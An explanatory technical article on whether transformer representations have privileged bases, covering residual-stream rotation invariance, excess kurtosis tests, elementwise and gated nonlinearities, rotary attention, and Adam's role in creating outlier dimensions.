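# Privileged bases in neural networks, and whether more efficient designs would remove them

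## What a privileged basis is and how it is measured

A neural network holds its intermediate results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers called coordinates. Each coordinate has an axis, the direction along which only that coordinate changes. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's architecture or training treats differently from other directions in the same space. A single coordinate can then have a meaning of its own. For example, it might be large whenever the text is in French and close to zero otherwise. Without a privileged basis, the choice of axes is arbitrary, and any meaning is in combinations of many coordinates.

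The term comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute. Researchers want to know whether they can learn anything by looking at one coordinate at a time. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, this depends on which part of the network they examine.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is several hundred in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as doing no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything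 that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score for each possible next token.

Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Each attention head identifies which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and adds a linear function of their vectors to the current token's stream. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by an "up-projection" matrix to get a hidden vector, typically four times as long as the stream. It then applies an elementwise nonlinearity, which is a function that acts on each coordinate separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A "down-projection" matrix maps the result back to $d$ numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

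A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Some authors also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream, even though the two behave very differently.

### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this noun is plural". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates and does not commit firmly to any. Its working assumption, which much of the field shares, is that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are active with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the vector is $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2$, and each additional active feature adds a term of the same form. The directions do not have to be coordinate axes under this assumption.

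A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that compressed five features into two dimensions and recovered them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two. Superposition causes interference, since activating one feature looks like faintly activating its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time and the ReLU filters out small amounts of noise.

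The residual stream has to carry a lot of information. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) estimates that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features, because when there are more features than neurons, some features have to share. A polysemantic neuron doesn't imply superposition, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes this point, drawing on a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. For example, two neurons can represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Sparse autoencoders,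 small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary, are used to look for feature directions whether or not they line up with neurons.

### Privileged axes and aligned features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains the term "privileged basis" with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the next weights are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the model computes the same function. Each coordinate now means something different, so no coordinate was special. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately "breaks the symmetry" because the weights after it can no longer undo $M$. This makes the axes different from other directions.

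Whether a network's design has a privileged basis can be determined from its equations. Whether the trained network's features lie along the axes can only be determined by measurement, and the degree to which they do is called basis alignment. A privileged basis makes it worth asking what a single coordinate means, but Elhage and colleagues state that it does not guarantee alignment and that features in such a basis often lie off the axes.

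The privileged axes can differ from the coordinate axes in which the computer stores the activations. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) built small image autoencoders whose nonlinearity acted along other directions. One had 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions. To see where the activations pointed, Bird swept a narrow cone around the plane spanned by two privileged directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. After training, the activations clustered around the directions along which the nonlinearity acted and showed no alignment with the coordinate axes. Ordinary networks apply their nonlinearities along the coordinate axes, so those are also the privileged axes.

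### Why the axes of the residual stream should mean nothing

Leaving normalization aside for a moment, every layer changes the stream $x$ in the same general way:

$$x \;\to\; x + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix through which the layer reads from the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix through which it writes to the stream, and $f$ is the nonlinear computation inside the layer. Let $R$ be any rotation, so that its inverse is its transpose, $R^\top$. We multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, so $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ and the embedding matrix $W_E$ becomes $R\,W_E$. We multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on the right, so $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ becomes $W_U R^\top$.

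In the altered network, the stream holds $Rx$ instead of $x$ after the embedding. The next layer computes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R x = W_{\text{in}}x$, so $f$ gets the same input as before and returns the same output. The layer then adds $R\,W_{\text{out}}f(W_{\text{in}}x)$ to the stream, which gives the original sum rotated by $R$. This repeats at every layer. At the end, $W_U R^\top R x = W_U x$, so the network's outputs are all unchanged even though every coordinate of the stream is different.

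The 2021 framework paper states this in a sentence. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves it as a theorem and calls the property computational invariance. Every trained transformer therefore belongs to an infinite family of transformers that compute the same function, and in almost all of them each coordinate of the residual stream is a mixture of the original's coordinates. They all have the same training loss, so if nothing else favors one of them, a feature should point in a random direction and contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate.

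The argument holds only if the same rotation is applied everywhere, from the embedding to the unembedding, because all layers add to one shared vector. The weights must also be free to absorb the rotation. Many models use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the argument still holds for them because the two rotated matrices remain transposes of each other. It fails if that matrix is frozen, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) treats a frozen, shared unembedding as fixing the axes.

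A transformer rescales, or normalizes, the stream before each layer reads it. The simpler method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating and normalizing give the same result in either order. A general invertible matrix can change lengths, so *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) restricts its version of the argument to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) when the model uses normalization.

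RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains form a diagonal matrix, which does not commute with rotations. For example, stretching the first coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then stretching. But a matrix multiplication follows immediately, so one can fold the gains into $W_{\text{in}}$, set them all to 1, and then rotate. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models in low precision, folds in the gains before rotating. It also assumes the "pre-norm" layout, in which normalization acts on the copy that a layer reads and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Folding removes the gains from the finished model, but during training they were separate parameters, one for each coordinate, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* counts them among the obstacles to rotation.

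LayerNorm, the older method, also has gains, and it subtracts the average of all coordinates from each of them. This removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so LayerNorm singles out the diagonal between all the axes, not any one axis. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. This turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs, and the theorem then applies to it.

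In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model whose normalization used one gain for all coordinates. They applied a random rotation to its weights after training. The loss, about 3.02 nats, rose by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

### Excess kurtosis

The same 2023 work turned the symmetry argument into a test. One can pick a random direction in $d$ dimensions by drawing $d$ numbers from a Gaussian (the bell curve) and rescaling them. So if features point in random directions, each feature's coordinates should look like Gaussian draws. A token's vector is a sum of features, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the vector's $d$ coordinates should also look like a bell curve. If their tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, something has singled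 out the axes.

Excess kurtosis measures heavy tails. For a vector with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and average $\bar{x}$ it is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

The fraction equals 3 for a Gaussian, so subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian a score of 0. Elhage and colleagues compute this score for each token and average it over many tokens.

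Suppose the stream has 1,280 dimensions, as that model's did, and a single feature of size 36 lies exactly on one axis. One coordinate is 36 and the other 1,279 are zero. The average square is $36^2/1280$, or about 1.01, and the average fourth power is $36^4/1280$, or about 1,312. Dividing the average fourth power by the square of the average square gives about 1,280. After subtracting 3 and correcting for the small average of the coordinates, the excess kurtosis is about 1,275. A random rotation preserves the vector's length and the information it carries, but the coordinates now have a typical size of $36/\sqrt{1280}$, or about 1, with either sign. The average square is unchanged, while the average fourth power falls to about 3 and the excess kurtosis to about 0.

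Activations in real models are far from Gaussian by this test. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch. Coordinates like these, with values many times larger than the rest, are called outlier dimensions. Applying a fixed random rotation to the same activations reduced their excess kurtosis to almost exactly 0. In a 12-million-parameter model that Caples and Neuhaus trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis exceeded 100 before rotation.

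The residual stream's structure helps heavy tails persist from layer to layer, though it doesn't explain where they come from. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that, for idealized random weights, passing a vector through a dense orthogonal matrix multiplies its excess kurtosis by about $1/d$, because every output averages over all the inputs. Adding a layer's output to the stream doesn't mix the coordinates already there, so a large value in one coordinate carries over to the next layer.

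A low score is weak evidence that the basis is unprivileged. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network with one feature on every axis would score 0 if the features' strengths followed a Gaussian. The excess kurtosis is also almost exactly 0 if each of the 1,280 coordinates represents its own yes-or-no feature, with 270 of them set to 1 and the rest to 0. A low score suggests an unprivileged basis only if we also assume that features are sparse, with few active at once, as most researchers believe.

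A high score can also mislead, because a single coordinate can produce it. If 1,279 coordinates hold Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that any features in them have no preferred direction, and one more coordinate is set to 36, the excess kurtosis is about 320. Nearly all of that comes from the one large coordinate, because kurtosis uses fourth powers, which give the largest values most of the weight. A high score is therefore good evidence that something treats the axes differently, but almost no evidence about whether the thousands of ordinary features lie along them.

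### Comparing the axes with rotated ones

A more direct way to test ordinary features is to rotate the axes and see whether anything gets worse. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this for the residual streams of 12 language models. They distinguish two ways an axis could matter. Separately trained models might end up with similar axes, which can be checked without knowing what the axes mean. An axis might also follow a property that people can name.

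In either case they start with a target, which can be another model's coordinates, brain recordings from people reading the same sentences, or labels for grammar and word meaning. For each target they find the single stream coordinate that correlates with it best, then measure that correlation on fresh data. They repeat the procedure after a random rotation and after a rotation optimized to make the match as good as possible. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not lower the correlation.

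A random rotation lowered the average correlation between models slightly, from 0.27 on the native axes to 0.25, and the drop appeared in all 12 pairs. For linguistic features, the drop ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly words evoke the senses. The optimized rotation beat the native axes for every model on every target, mostly by a wide margin. The "partially canonical" in the paper's title reflects these results, though "slightly" would be more accurate for the residual stream. Outlier dimensions could explain part of even this small gap, because a random rotation spreads them over all the new axes, which by itself makes those axes worse matches for everything else. de Varda and colleagues dropped the first token of each sentence, whose activations were often orders of magnitude larger and had inflated the results, but some coordinates could still be large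 on ordinary tokens and contribute to the difference.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained copies of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, except along directions fixed by shared input and output weights. This is the result expected from the symmetry argument, and a preference for the native axes as weak as 0.02 changes that expectation only slightly.

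### Two bases, two questions

None of this applies to the neurons inside MLP layers, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so later weights cannot undo a rotation. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) disguises a model's activations by transforming them. It can use any orthogonal matrix on the residual stream, but in the MLP's hidden layer it can use only permutations, which reorder the neurons.

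Retraining the later layers does not make up for the rotation either. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated one layer's values just before the nonlinearity in an image classifier with 92% accuracy, froze that layer and retrained the ones after it. They continued layer by layer, and the damage was about as bad as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights. However, neurons did not match up well between image networks trained from different random starting points, even allowing for reordering, so an architecture can have a privileged basis without determining what each axis represents.

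MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the layer applies an elementwise step. It is still unclear how closely features align with that basis, and whether a more efficient or better layer could work without the elementwise step.

Nothing in the architecture gives the residual stream special axes, but trained models have them anyway. Training seems to be responsible. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, and found that the advantage of the native axes averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The 2023 experiments had already pointed to Adam, the standard optimizer, as the most likely cause, because it rescales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient history. If that is right, a different optimizer could remove the residual stream's special axes without removing the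 neurons' privileged basis.

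## How elementwise nonlinearities create neurons

A rotation mixes a vector's coordinates, while an elementwise nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so the result depends on which of the two comes first.

### ReLU and a 45-degree rotation

ReLU does not treat all directions alike, because rotating a vector before applying ReLU and rotating it back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU replaces the negative coordinate of $(1,-1)$ with zero and returns $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees anticlockwise, we get $(\sqrt{2},0)$. This vector has no negative coordinate, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back returns $(1,-1)$.

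The next matrix can undo a rotation of the residual stream, but it can't undo a rotation applied just before ReLU, because ReLU discards information and the axes determine which information it discards. ReLU turns $(-1,1)$ into $(0,1)$, so the second neuron is active. If we first rotate $(-1,1)$ counterclockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes $(-\sqrt{2},0)$, and ReLU returns $(0,0)$. A down-projection maps zeros to zeros whatever its weights are, so it can't recover the signal.

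Smooth functions have the same effect. Tanh, an S-shaped function, squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The usual notation, $\tanh(x)$, makes it easy to forget that the function depends on the axes, so Bird writes it out in full:

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot e_i)\, e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$. The function takes the component of $x$ along each axis, applies the nonlinearity to it, and places the result along the same axis.

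An elementwise function commutes with every rotation only if it multiplies all coordinates by the same constant. An MLP layer built on such a function would be linear, so a single matrix could replace it. A nonlinearity that commutes with every rotation has to use the whole vector at once, for example by rescaling it according to its length.

### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists, for common designs, the changes to the weights that leave a layer's output the same. If a layer has no nonlinearity, you can multiply its hidden vector by any invertible matrix and cancel the change by multiplying the next weight matrix by the inverse. If the layer applies the same function to every coordinate, you can still reorder the neurons, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.

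ReLU also allows rescaling, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output. Tanh allows sign flips instead, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $z$. It has neither property, so it allows only reordering.

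None of these changes mixes two neurons. Reordering changes a neuron's index and rescaling changes the size of its activations, but the neuron still responds to the same inputs.

These lists are close to complete. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two networks that compute the same function have the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks have some exceptions. For example, a neuron whose input is always negative always outputs zero, so its exact bias makes no difference. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues report a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary. Experiments on deeper networks found that extra symmetries become less likely as width increases and more likely as depth increases. So in most cases, the function an MLP computes nearly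 determines its neurons.

### Gated layers

Llama, Qwen and many other language models use a gated MLP layer. The most common kind, SwiGLU, has two up-projections and multiplies their results coordinate by coordinate:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for the elementwise product, and a neuron is one coordinate of $h$. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, point out that either SiLU or the product alone is enough to block rotations.

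Suppose both factors are $(1,-1)$. Their elementwise product is $(1,1)$. If we rotate both factors by 45 degrees, each becomes $(\sqrt{2},0)$ and their product is $(2,0)$. Rotating that product back gives $(\sqrt{2},-\sqrt{2})$ instead of $(1,1)$. Bilinear layers, which drop the SiLU and keep only the product, therefore also have a privileged basis. To get rid of neurons, a designer would have to remove the product as well as the activation function.

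The 2026 paper *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* proves that one can reorder the neurons of a SwiGLU layer but not rotate them freely. It extends the reordering result to other gated layers, provided that both up-projections and the down-projection change together. Because a neuron's output is proportional to the branch without the SiLU, one can also multiply the neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The overall sign of a gated neuron is therefore arbitrary, although two inputs that give it opposite signs still do so after any such rescaling.

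Rotating the hidden vector $h$ takes extra computation while the model runs. Bento and Seabra rotate $h$ to make it easier to store in few bits. They can fold the inverse rotation into the down-projection, but they have to compute the rotation itself for every token. This adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the running time of the MLP layer at the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, even though they only mix neurons within blocks of 64.

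### Attention heads and rotary planes

Attention also has a nonlinearity, but it acts on scores between tokens rather than on the coordinates of a vector. Each head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a relevance score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix.

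Rotating vectors and then taking their weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum first and then rotating it. One can therefore rotate all the value vectors in an attention head and fold the inverse rotation into the output matrix, which Bento and Seabra do without adding computation at run time. Zhao and colleagues note that any invertible matrix works in place of the rotation, as long as it acts within one head. Different heads weight the tokens differently, so one can swap whole heads but can't mix their coordinates.

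Without position encoding, queries and keys are just as free. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and every key by the inverse of its transpose, every score stays the same:

$$(\Lambda q) \cdot (\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q \cdot k$$

This freedom includes stretching, which can change even the angle between two queries without changing the function the model computes, as Yao, Li and Liu showed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). Individual coordinates are therefore even less meaningful here than in the residual stream, where normalization rules out stretching.

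Most recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes much of this freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, as a vector in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The rate of rotation differs between pairs. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ then depends on their positions only through the difference $m - n$.

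A change of basis now has to commute with these rotations at every position. If it mixed two planes that turn at different speeds, the scores would change. Bento and Seabra find that the only remaining rotations turn each plane by its own fixed angle. In a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. Yao and colleagues add that one can also stretch each plane by its own factor in the queries and shrink it by the same factor in the keys. RoPE therefore singles out planes but not axes. Rotating a plane's two coordinates together doesn't affect the output, so neither coordinate has a meaning of its own.

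The difference can matter in practice. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tests an optimizer that accounts for the symmetries of each layer. In the test task, a small transformer first memorizes its training examples and only later learns the general rule. Final accuracy was 0.977 when the optimizer used the symmetry of RoPE's planes. It was 0.955 when the optimizer treated every rotation as allowed, and results then varied about twice as much between random seeds. The gap is small and comes from a single toy task, but it is in the direction the equations predict.

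### Moving the nonlinearity off the coordinate axes

None of these equations determines whether a trained network's features lie on the neuron axes. When experiments find features there, the cause is hard to identify because several parts of ordinary training favour the same axes, including Adam and the output of an image classifier, which has one coordinate for each label.

Bird built the autoencoders with off-axis nonlinearities to separate these causes. These networks applied tanh along directions spread as evenly as possible. When there are twice as many directions as coordinates, one for each end of each axis, this is ordinary tanh with its axes rotated to an arbitrary angle, as in the 24-neuron network with 48 privileged directions.

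Bird then chose training methods that favour no axes. The networks learned by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, started from Gaussian random weights, and had no normalization layers. Their task was to compress and reconstruct images, so there were no labels to favour an axis. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR. In the smaller networks, no nonlinearity came before the layer that Bird measured, so any clustering had to come from the encoder's learned weights rather than from tanh squashing the activations into a shape with corners.

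The cone that Bird swept through the activations extended about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. Before training, almost no activations fell inside it. After training, the share of test images inside the cone peaked each time it passed a privileged direction, but the height of the peaks varied from around 90% in some planes to almost nothing in many others. Bird repeated the measurement on a 10-neuron network, sweeping cones between random directions and between the coordinate axes. The random directions produced no peaks, and the coordinate axes produced one small peak that could be a coincidence.

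Activations can also move away from the privileged directions. When Bird used 25 directions in 24 dimensions, the activations in the small networks gathered as far from those directions as possible. With 96 directions, they still avoided them, but only loosely. Bird tentatively attributes this to capacity. A space with $n$ axes has $2n$ places at the ends of the axes but $2^n$ in the corners between them, so a network that requires more capacity might use the corners. The nonlinearity determines how the activations are arranged in either case, but the neurons are easy to read only when the activations line up with the privileged directions.

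The Spotlight experiments did not include a comparison with a nonlinearity that treats all directions alike. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) added one by applying tanh to the length of the vector and leaving its direction unchanged. Along the coordinate axes, this function gives the same values as elementwise tanh. Activations in the elementwise networks tended to form tight clusters arranged around the axes, while those in the other networks were mostly spread smoothly. A similar comparison with variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, also linked the structure to the symmetry of the function. Bird (2026) concludes in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* that individual neurons are an artefact of the functions designers chose.

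These experiments are good evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity is enough to align activations with its axes. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the measured layers had between 10 and 24 coordinates and the networks had no attention or residual stream. Clustering also doesn't show that each axis has a meaning. In one CIFAR network, Bird found a neuron that separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs and horses, perhaps because it responded to sky and water. But Bird picked this neuron by hand, calls the interpretation subjective, and found other neurons with no such pattern.

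### Rotated layers and repeated runs

Larger image networks also depend on their axes. In the classifier that Brown and colleagues rotated layer by layer, retraining could not restore performance even when they rotated only one layer. Rotating later layers hurt performance more than rotating the first few. Earlier work had shown that the first layers of a vision network can have random weights with little loss in performance, so the network may depend less on what these layers learn.

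This experiment shows that features learned for one set of axes are not preserved when ReLU acts along another set. It doesn't show that a given feature must lie on an axis, or that it lies on the same one in every training run. Brown and colleagues tested whether the poor match between separate runs improves in wider networks. Agreement between the best-matched neurons hardly changed, even in networks 32 times wider than the base model. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones.

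Wide networks tolerate noise well, which explains much of an earlier result that seemed to show the opposite, that neurons correspond between networks. Other researchers had reordered the neurons of one wide network to match another and then averaged their weights, and found that the averaged network can work almost as well as the originals. Brown and colleagues showed that averaging gets easier with width even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random.

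For both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, agreement between two networks rose sharply when they shared their first two blocks of layers and only the rest were trained separately. What an axis represents in a later layer therefore seems to depend partly on what the earlier layers learned.

### Why alignment stays partial

Superposition would produce this kind of disagreement even if both networks had learned the same features. If each neuron in network A represents one feature and a neuron in network B mixes three equally, the correlation between that neuron and its best match in A is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. If both networks mix two features per neuron but pair them differently, with features 1 and 2 together in A and features 2 and 3 together in B, the correlation is 0.5. Both examples come from *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden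 alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025).

Longon and colleagues trained toy networks to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different seeds often stored the same features, but almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features, and compared these learned features instead of the neurons. Agreement rose greatly for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because these had fewer features in common. The deeper layers of ImageNet classifiers also agreed better when compared this way. Some of the disagreement that Brown and colleagues measured could therefore come from how networks distribute features over neurons rather than from which features they learn.

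*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks' neurons do have to match under stricter conditions: the task must be hard enough, both networks must be about as small as the task allows, and they must agree up to a linear map in adjacent layers. This doesn't contradict the image experiments, because a classifier 32 times wider than the standard one is far from minimal. The result suggests that efficiency could make neurons more consistent across networks, since a network with no spare capacity has fewer ways to arrange its features.

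Spare capacity can also help neurons specialize. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs with 4,096 neurons on synthetic data made up of separate clusters. Many neurons specialized in one cluster, and a substantial fraction of these fired mainly on inputs from it. In two of the experiments, keeping only the specialized neurons and refitting the output weights recovered most of the test performance. The neurons in these networks, which used an elementwise nonlinearity, specialized without any outside pressure. But a few separate clusters are much easier to divide among neurons than the contents of ordinary text, where features probably far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

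### Neurons in large language models

A single neuron in a language model often has several functions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) split the weights of single neurons into several components, each tied to a group of related tokens. These components accounted for a substantial part of what the neurons did. One of the models tested was Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with gated MLP layers. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and a negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so the same neuron can promote one group of tokens on some inputs and a different group on others. The method detects only features related to vocabulary, not others such as those that track a token's position. The researchers also chose layers that were well aligned with the vocabulary, two in each of two models, so the results don't show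 how common such neurons are.

A neuron that carries information about several features can still be worth studying. De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis is privileged if it carries more information about a feature than a random direction does, even if it also carries information about other features. They found small differences between native and rotated axes, but they compared them only in the residual stream, so these differences are little evidence about MLP neurons. For MLP neurons, they cite a 2026 result that circuits traced through a language model's neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This would be surprising if the features were unrelated to the neuron axes.

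De Varda and colleagues also contrast their results with those of Khosla and colleagues, who found that the native axes of convolutional vision networks come much closer to the best possible rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes. The difference might also arise simply because convolutional networks apply elementwise nonlinearities throughout and the residual stream has none.

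MLP neurons and residual stream coordinates could still be connected. Each neuron adds its output to the stream through its own column of the down-projection. If a few neurons supply most of what reaches one coordinate, that coordinate could inherit their preferences. De Varda and colleagues suggest this as one possible origin of the weak preference they measured, but they have not tested it. There would also have to be a reason for the down-projection to concentrate a neuron's output on a few coordinates, because nothing in the architecture favours that over spreading it across all of them.

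## How Adam singles out coordinates in the residual stream

Adam is the leading suspected cause of the residual stream's outlier dimensions. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, and each weight that writes to the stream contributes to a single coordinate, so the rescaling happens along the coordinate axes.

### One step of Adam

A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient $g$ by a small learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights $w$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

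$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g \odot g$$

It then divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The square root and the division act on each entry separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both slightly below 1, control how quickly old gradients fade. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

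On the first step, $\hat m$ is $g$ and $\hat v$ is $g \odot g$, so Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size and only the sign remains. Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is $(3,1)$. Leaving out the minus sign, Adam's step points along $(1,1)$. If we rotate the space of weights by 45 degrees anticlockwise, the gradient becomes $(\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$. Both entries are positive, so Adam again steps along $(1,1)$, and rotating this step back gives a step along $(1,0)$. Plain gradient descent gives a step along $(3,1)$ whether or not we rotate the space and then rotate the step back.

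The two results differ because squaring does not commute with rotation. Squaring the entries of $(3,1)$ and then rotating gives about $(5.7, 7.1)$, while rotating first and then squaring gives $(2, 8)$.

Gradient descent, unlike Adam, takes the same steps in rotated coordinates. If $f$ is the loss and $R$ a rotation, the rotated problem has the loss $f(R^\top w)$, and its gradient at the point $Rw$ is $R\,\nabla f(w)$. Gradient descent therefore moves $Rw$ to $R\,(w - \eta\nabla f(w))$, which is the rotated result of the original step. Momentum doesn't change this, because it replaces the gradient with a running average of gradients, and averaging commutes with rotation. Adam commutes only with reordering the weights and flipping their signs, the same changes that leave a layer of tanh neurons intact.

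Rotating the residual stream by a matrix $R$ also rotates the weights. Each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream becomes $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, which mixes the weights that lead from one neuron to the different coordinates of the stream. If SGD starts from the rotated weights, it ends at the rotated model. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every rotation, so SGD is equally likely to end at any rotated version of a given model. SGD therefore can't favour any axis of the stream, provided that the architecture has no parameters tied to single coordinates, such as normalization gains. Adam can favour some axes, but we can't tell from this algebra how strong the effect is.

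### Ruling out normalization and rounding

The researcher Tim Dettmers had found residual stream coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues followed up on this in their 2023 experiments. They found outlier dimensions in their own 200-million-parameter model too, and checked two explanations that don't involve the optimizer.

One suspected cause was LayerNorm. The researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain and so treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, and the tails of its activation distribution were just as heavy or slightly heavier.

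The other was rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that networks might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The rotation test had shown that the trained model's predictions didn't depend on its axes, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

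To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer read the stream through the same rotation and wrote to it through the inverse. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write had its own rotation. The weights can absorb these rotations, so both models could represent the same functions as the original. Their losses differed slightly from the original's early in training, but after about a billion tokens the difference was within noise.

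In both models, the residual stream had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly 0. The researchers then measured the vectors after the rotation, just before the MLP's up-projection. There, the shared-rotation model had tails about as heavy as the original model's. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mainly in early layers.

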